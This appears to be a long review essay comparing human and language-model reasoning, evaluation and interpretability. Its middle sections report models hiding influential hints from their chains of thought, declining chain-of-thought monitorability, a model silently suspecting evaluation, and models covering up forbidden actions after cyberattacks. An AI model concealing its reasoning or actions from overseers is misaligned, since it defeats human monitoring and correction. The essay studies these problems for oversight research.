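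In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers at a time. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the amount carried into the hundreds column before rounding is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. If the true amount is 1.02, a slight underestimate can bring it below 1, making the model's digit one too low. The model's mistakes did cluster where this amount was close to a whole number.

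A person who forgets to carry gets a digit that is one too low, as in Turing's example of 105621 instead of 105721. A language model's mistake can look the same, but Wen and colleagues' account predicts that the model's errors will be concentrated in sums where it is a close call whether to carry. There is no obvious reason for a distracted child's errors to follow that pattern.

Neural networks can learn to carry digits in arithmetic. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained only on multiplication, that represented the carry explicitly when the problems were in a suitable format. The paper suggests that large models don't do this because their training data never required it. These findings mainly concern how large models calculate when they answer at once, since they can also write out the columns in a chain of thought, as a child does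 on paper.

### Believable conclusions and common answers

Suppose someone argues that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because cows also need water and aren't flowers. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%. Psychologists call this a content effect, because what an argument is about influences how people judge its logic.

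Language models show content effects too. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested several models on arguments of this kind, on simpler inferences and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. They report that the models, like people, did better when the content supported the logic. But on the card puzzle, large models did much better than people and made different mistakes. The similarity may come from imitating human writing, or it may have arisen independently, because believable conclusions are usually true and any system that learns from experience might learn to rely on believability.

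Irrelevant material can also affect models when it has little effect on people. Lappin describes experiments in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. Reading another text first pushed people's ratings towards the middle of the scale, but seeing a picture first had little effect. Pictures did push models' ratings towards the middle. Lappin suggests that people filter out the picture, while a model keeps it as part of the context.

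*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, describes how training to predict text influences language models. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a careful person working letter by letter should do about equally well. Models also did better on common versions of a task than on rare versions that were no more complicated. McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers should evaluate language models as a distinct type of system, shaped by its own training, rather than as if they were people.

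### Stew on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on 433 short problems about everyday events. In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and participants must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. 79% of people correctly chose colder, but fewer than 1% chose it when the problem had stew instead of coffee. Many problems involved directions. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, but people often got this wrong, and they did worse when the object was a nearby painting.

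People were right 71% of the time. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs, was right 61% of the time and tended to get the same types of problem wrong (a correlation of 0.89 across types). People's mistakes were not simply due to inattention. When a second group answered questions twice, those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of this likeness in the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Some heads responded mainly to relations that mattered, such as "north of" or "south of", and others to details that didn't, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details made the models much less like people. Switching off the heads that responded to relevant relations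 had less effect than switching off heads at random. They concluded that the models resemble people because of pattern matching. However, switching off the detail-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so part of the lost likeness may simply result from damage to the models.

There is another way to explain the stew. People expect a storyteller to mention things for a reason, and someone who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat it, whereas few people heat coffee on a stove. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, so some answers they counted as mistakes may be reasonable guesses about what the story meant.

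### What "if" suggests

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied guesses of this kind. If someone tells Paul, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you €50", they normally mean that he will get the money only if he mows. But "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" means that the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry. In logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so neither conclusion strictly follows.

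They tested 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. When the lawn in a story had not been mowed, people concluded more than 88% of the time that Paul did not get the money. In the pizza cases, they concluded 57% of the time that the pizza was there even though nobody was hungry. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closely followed the logical definition and drew neither conclusion reliably. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer in 97% of the lawn cases but only 17% of the pizza cases. Models designed for reasoning did no better overall than the rest.

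Morosi and colleagues describe this as a failure to consider context. But their scoring treated the usual human interpretation as correct, so a model lost marks if it kept to what the sentence strictly implied. The results are better evidence that the models differed from people than that they reasoned badly.

### Weighing evidence

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated collecting evidence from drawing a conclusion. A player sees four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the other three half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is unusual.

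Bayes' rule gives the best conclusion. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the unusual one. If button A shows red on the first press, its chance rises to 37.5%. If it shows green, its chance falls to about 6%, so a green result is more informative. The best strategy is to press the available button most likely to be the unusual one on each turn. A player who applied Bayes' rule and followed this strategy perfectly would be right 67.8% of the time.

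Guiomar and colleagues found that people were right about 61% of the time, and the best models did about as well. Several models that wrote a long chain of thought matched or beat people at drawing a conclusion from the evidence they had, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press for evidence. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from poor choices of evidence by only 3.0. The researchers also fitted a mathematical model to the choices and found that extended reasoning made the language models' strategies more like people's.

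### Do human biases fade as models improve?

Some language models calculate and infer as people do. In 2024, Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues found that Google's larger PaLM 2 models were more logical than both the smaller ones and people, although even the largest shared some human fallacies. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, compared with 71% for people, but their answers matched people's less closely because they avoided many common human mistakes.

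The effect that *Embers of Autoregression* described has also weakened. McCoy and colleagues later tested OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks. But its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, so training for reasoning had reduced the influence of predicting text but not removed it.

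On the button task, by contrast, extended reasoning made models more human-like. People were already close to the best possible strategy there, so a model that improved would come to resemble them. In the stew problems, people gave the answer that counted as wrong, so an improving model would become less like them. A model's growing likeness to people on one task is therefore a poor guide to whether it will become more like them on another. Where the right answer depends on what a speaker probably meant, as in the promise about the lawn, a model can become more logical without becoming more useful in conversation.

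### Predicting people's choices

Developers can also train a model to resemble people, as the makers of Maia did in chess. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama that they trained further on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of these experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when an experiment's cover story changed, for example when magic carpets replaced spaceships. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human thinking.

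Critics reply that predicting choices doesn't explain them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions. It had apparently learned regularities in the data that don't depend on understanding the task. Psychologists can still use Centaur to find patterns that their own theories miss.

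### Are people pattern matchers too?

Critics often dismiss a model's reasoning as mere pattern matching when irrelevant details change its answers. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that by this standard, people don't really reason either. In earlier work, Lupyan found that many people who know what an even number is will still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. Studdiford and Lupyan think that pattern matching suits everyday life, where the details usually matter, and that people manage logic and arithmetic largely by learning special procedures and using pen and paper.

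This is a fair reply to anyone who treats such mistakes as proof that a machine can't reason. It is weaker as an account of how people think. Studdiford and Lupyan's evidence about mechanisms comes entirely from switching off parts of the models, which they couldn't do with their human participants. The models had also learned from human writing, so they could have picked up people's typical mistakes without sharing their causes. And people can do more than match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who gets a direction problem wrong can step back and see the mistake, and that people may well have abstract models of the world that they don't always use.

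In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) warns against a broader form of this inference. LLMorphism is his word for the biased belief that human minds work like language models. He thinks people may adopt it because the models talk so much like us. He accepts some comparisons, since people also make predictions, imitate one another and recombine what they have learned. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer a similar mind from similar language while ignoring bodies, feelings, personal history and responsibility to others. He suggests that the belief could lead employers to see workers as replaceable producers of text, or doctors to pay too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look. He offers these effects as hypotheses, and there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is.

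Studdiford and Lupyan's argument is more careful than the inference Capraro describes, because it relies on detailed patterns of mistakes rather than on fluent language. But even this evidence can mislead, since a model and a child can use different methods on a long sum and make the same mistake.

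## Can people understand machine reasoning?

When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which it hadn't used. Asking a machine how it reached an answer is therefore an unreliable way to find out. People can also read what it writes while it works, look inside the network, or try to learn the concepts it uses. Mathematicians have had a pressing reason to try to understand machine reasoning since the summer of 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs faster than anyone could read them.

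### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. It can be a sound argument for the right answer and still be unfaithful, if the model reached that answer in some other way. Researchers don't know the process in advance, so they test faithfulness by adding something that should influence the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

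In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought acknowledge what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In some cases the user remarked that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and in others the answer appeared in data attached to the question. If a model chose C without the hint and A with it, the hint had probably made the difference. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so the researchers estimated how often this happened by chance and adjusted for it. When the hint appeared to have changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Brevity doesn't explain Claude's omissions, because its chains of thought were longer on average when they left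 out the hint than when they acknowledged it.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Both models date from early 2025, and the hints were unusually easy to use, since a model can copy "A" without writing anything down. Later in 2025 the evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the text then nearly always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore good evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needs to write it out to get there. Similarly, a student multiplying 4,738 by 629 on paper has to write down the real working, but one who can do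 23 × 14 in their head may write out the school method afterwards because the teacher expects it.

### More reasoning without words

Models increasingly don't need to write out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less informative to monitors than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside safety researchers had already said that Astra reasons less in visible text, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

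Developers had hoped to preserve this source of evidence by leaving it alone. If training rewards only the result and never the text that leads to it, the model gains nothing directly by making the text look good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, but called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Pachocki was one of the paper's authors. By September 2026 Pachocki was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

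- Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, so it is harder to keep the reasoning itself free of supervision.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it.
- Better pre-training makes them much more capable before they write anything.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text after pre-training could do more without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The study calls both measures imperfect stand-ins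 for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

This evidence comes mainly from two companies reporting on their own products. They have little to gain by saying that their models are becoming harder to check, which makes the reports more credible. The trend doesn't mean that models are hiding anything. People who learn to picture an abacus stop moving real beads without trying to hide their calculations, but an observer who could once watch the beads now has to rely on what they say or on a brain scan.

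### Turning activity into words

Interpretability research, the equivalent of the brain scan, explains a network's behaviour from its internal activity. It works well on some short chains of reasoning. In the Anthropic study that traced Claude's addition, researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model had taken a step that it didn't write down and that a person would probably have taken too. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

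Newer tools translate the activity directly. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that was better at finding the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the example above, though they present the result as preliminary.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, obtain whole descriptions of a model's internal activity. They make two copies of the model. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and describes it in English. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

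In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed researchers were evaluating it but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. The tool can therefore recover some of what a chain of thought leaves out.

But the training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not for being true. In principle the two copies could use English phrases as a private code, as the person on the telephone might say "Tuesday" to mean "blue". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly favour descriptions that are faithful or that people can interpret. Nevertheless, they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in three Claude models. For example, a reader could learn a user's occupation from them when the conversation implied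 it. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but each sentence still needs checking.

### Why the aim of a complete explanation lost ground

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to break a network into understandable components and describe how they interact to produce everything the network does. In December 2026 Lindsey explained why the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translation into text was making progress. The team also had more urgent work, because models had carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the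 main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to directly useful problems on which the team can measure its progress.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more optimistic. Others were pessimistic mainly because single neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks put unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run out of room, and that understanding a network therefore requires separating the concepts first, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. Almost none of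 the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network that had done most to convince them, made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them did. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons even in the largest language models.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on language models. It reports that neurons are active only on some inputs, and that short descriptions cover what they do and predict when they will be active. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises one test in which removing the weakest 92% of the neurons' activity increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. It also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the method would work on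 those companies' unpublished designs.

If Goodfire is right, one obstacle to explaining a model completely is smaller than researchers feared, but another remains. A list describing every neuron in a large model would be extremely long, and a person could understand each entry without understanding how millions of neurons together produce a plan or a proof.

### New words for machine concepts

Translation into English is also limited if a network uses a concept that no person has, because the description can give only the nearest human concept or a long, clumsy paraphrase. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so researchers who look inside a model for familiar concepts will tend to find those and miss the others. They recommend inventing words, as people do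 when they meet something new. A useful word would be specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse.

They showed how a model could learn such a word. They added one new word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until instructions containing it produced the right kind of answer. One of their words controlled the length of answers, and another made them more varied.

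In a later paper, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain new words of this kind. For a word that stood for very short answers, a model offered "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the answers became much shorter, so the word apparently had a meaning for the model that it doesn't have for people. The words in a chain of thought or a translated description may therefore not mean what they usually do.

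The experiments show that new words can steer a model, but length and variety are concepts people already have. The experiments also don't show that a person who can use a word to get results understands what it stands for. People usually need examples to learn an unfamiliar concept, and the best evidence that they can do this comes from chess.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero for unfamiliar concepts. They compared lines of play that the program preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and treated each pattern of internal activity that distinguished them as a candidate concept. They tested whether a concept was new by checking whether activity from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than activity from human games did. They tested whether it was teachable by training an earlier version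 of AlphaZero, which hadn't learned the concept, on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version played better in other positions of the same kind.

In the last stage, four leading grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied what AlphaZero would have played there, and then chose moves in new positions illustrating the same concepts. Nobody gave them a definition or a name for the concepts. All four did better on the new positions, though by very different amounts.

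The study had only four players. It also had no comparison group that studied good moves with no shared concept, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers had selected only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the results don't show whether people could learn the others. Still, some of the best chess players in the world learned something from a program that had never seen a human game, which is evidence that people can learn some concepts developed without them.

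### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test because success there means knowing why something is true, not just choosing a good move. It also offers many cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

In May, an OpenAI model answered a question that Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points is placed on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only barely faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. They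 must have understood the construction well to improve it.

Ten more results followed in the summer. Aaronson recounts in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that one concerned what happens when players repeat a quantum game many times in parallel, a problem the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on as a student. Yuen (2026) responds to the batch in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, where he also discusses a group, an algebraic structure, that finite sets of rearrangements cannot approximate. Nobody had found such a group before, but he calls this example simple and easy to describe.

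On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. One paper proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial ones have a real part of exactly 1/2. Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude models at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis.

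Only a minority of these results are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying a vast number of cases. This makes the results harder to dismiss as something other than reasoning. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. The rest are mostly general arguments, so people have a line of reasoning to follow if they can.

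### Strange constructions and familiar tricks

Experts have described the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as the most alien. The conjecture implies that, on the usual assumptions, no efficient algorithm for a large family of optimisation problems can get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. The proof depends on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test can detect errors. Researchers had tried several well-known codes, but the model invented a new one with a recursive structure, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness".

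However, some of her difficulty came from the writing. She complained that the paper used earlier results without explaining why they applied, and that its citations were often irrelevant. To find out what one component guaranteed, she asked Astra, which assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. A badly written human proof can be just as hard to follow. She also thought there might be another proof using a more natural code, in which case the theorem doesn't require a proof this strange.

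Other mathematicians recognised their own ideas. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found his favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with a more flexible object from another field, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. For a problem about which equations have solutions in fractions, the usual approach was to look for a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model found an argument that doesn't need such a formula.

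These cases suggest that machine proofs use a good deal of human mathematics, as expected of models trained on it, but combine it in ways no single specialist would have thought of. That would make the proofs hard to read at first, but people could eventually understand them.

But hardly anyone had understood the October papers when they appeared. Aaronson wrote the next day that this was true of almost all the proofs, and that the race to understand them had just begun. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, expected it to take months to check and digest the papers in his area, and said the quality of the writing varied wildly. Leech and colleagues report that another paper built on the zeta-function result within days, but using that result takes less understanding than following its 199-page proof.

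The models' own working helped little, because OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the attempts for only ten of the proofs. Even the full record would have been hard to use. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, or roughly 750,000 to 15 million words. Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought of that length would have to be summarised, and the reader would then depend on the summary.

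### Checking without understanding

Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a mathematician be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and the earlier steps. This check is mechanical and requires no understanding of the theorem. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

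People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the kernel checks a proof only against what the author wrote down. If someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes accidentally defined "prime" to include 9, Lean might accept a correct proof of a different, easier claim. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October problems came with complete Lean proofs, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. The zeta function statement is easy to check because it is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard library. A mathematician can read it in a few minutes and ignore the proof.

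A computer can verify a proof that people would struggle to understand. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Lean's kernel accepts both versions, but people have a much better chance of finding the ideas the argument depends on in the shorter one.

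Machines can therefore help with understanding as well as proof, by shortening arguments, filling in missing explanations and answering questions, as Astra did for Moshkovitz. Readers can check the formal steps with Lean, but Lean cannot check whether an explanation in English identifies the idea that makes the proof work. Nicholas Williams, also in Proofs and Prompts, wrote that the end goal "must always be human understanding", and that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are worth making. A proof that only a kernel can check settles the original question but gives them less help with that decision.

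## How can a mind unlike ours be tested?

The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a proof is correct no matter who found it, but one proof doesn't show what its author can do next. Anyone who wants to use an AI system for new work has to infer its abilities from a sample of tasks, as teachers do with students. A child who multiplies 23 by 14 and gets 322 can probably multiply 27 by 16 too, because hardly any child could get 322 without knowing how to multiply. The inference fails if the test-taker has another way to reach the right answer.

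### The horse that did sums

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Some people suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

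Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes without meaning to, and even Pfungst couldn't suppress his own well enough to stop Hans from reading them.

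The 1904 study ruled out fraud but not a skill that nobody had thought of. Neural networks can also succeed in ways that nobody expected. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by whether the picture included a ruler, since rulers appeared more often in photographs of cancers than in those of harmless growths.

### Mitchell's six principles

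In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either. Her six principles are:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
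2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test for other strategies that would produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether success carries over to new ones.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a performance.
5. Distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it is able to do.
6. Study the failures, and treat negative results as worth publishing.

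Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and says AI researchers largely ignore it. She shows how psychologists apply it with a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one puppet pushed it to the top and another pushed it back down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred kind behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, infants preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. When it bounced in both scenes, they showed no preference. The first group disputed this experiment in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

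Mitchell's group applied the fourth principle in its own work on abstract puzzles. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), by the AI researcher François Chollet, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 of these puzzles. Mitchell's group gave o3 and models from Anthropic and Google a simpler set and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models.

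The models received the colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 8 for light blue, and one model's rule depended on numerical properties of these codes, which a person looking at colours could not have used. Mitchell thinks the rules the models stated reflect how they solved the puzzles, because the rules nearly always fitted the grids the models produced. But Claude's story about carrying the one also fitted its answer of 95, so such a fit is only moderate evidence.

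### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the conditions under which an exam for people is a valid test of a machine. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible use of it as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People could hold any interpretation in a set F_h, and language models any in a set F_l. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S with this property:

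if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets every keystone question right must have understood the concept. Suppose children misunderstand long multiplication in only two ways. Some forget to carry, which gives 312 for 23 × 14, and others forget to move the second row one place to the left, which gives 115. This one sum is then a keystone question, because only a child who understands the method will answer 322. A machine that has memorised the answer will also give 322 but may fail at 27 × 16. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built. Block's machine with every answer written down would be an extreme case.

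"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that human exams are valid for language models if the ways a model can interpret a concept (F_l) are the same as the ways people can (F_h). It would be enough if people could misunderstand a concept in every way a model can, but someone would still have to show this.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they could define. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias 94.2% of the time. When applying the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed about 40% of the time when writing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly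 said that the word didn't rhyme.

Such a model might have a consistent but unusual idea of the concept, or no consistent idea at all. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and then, in a separate query, classify them as fitting the concept or not. On a scale where 0 means a model never contradicted itself and 1 means it did no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04.

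*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study didn't give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first point. When they counted a model as passing only if it also classified several examples correctly, it did only modestly better on further questions. But the missing comparison is a serious gap, because they claim that no person would fail in this way and support this only with examples of mistakes. The study does show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, could use a concept.

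### Failing for the wrong reason

Turing worried that a machine that can think might fail a test because it isn't like a person. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines often mistake such failures for a lack of ability, an error psychologists have learned to avoid. Babies, for example, drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

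Removing an obstacle to a task can also confirm that a mind differs from ours. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to speak, perhaps because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison "species-fair":

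- **Give the machine human limits.** Researchers can pass its pictures through a model of the human retina, for example, before asking whether it is fooled by details that people can't see.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** A network that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" may have had to choose from a fixed list, so researchers can make people choose from its labels too.
- **Give each its own materials.** People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch is slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which looked like a fundamental difference until researchers chose patches to suit the networks. Their accuracy then collapsed suddenly too.

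One difference between people and networks remained after checks of this kind. Nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Poor resolution didn't explain the failure, and people and networks had the same two labels to choose from.

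*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two biases. The first, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by checking which one it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the model doesn't have to answer a question about grammar to show that it follows the rules.

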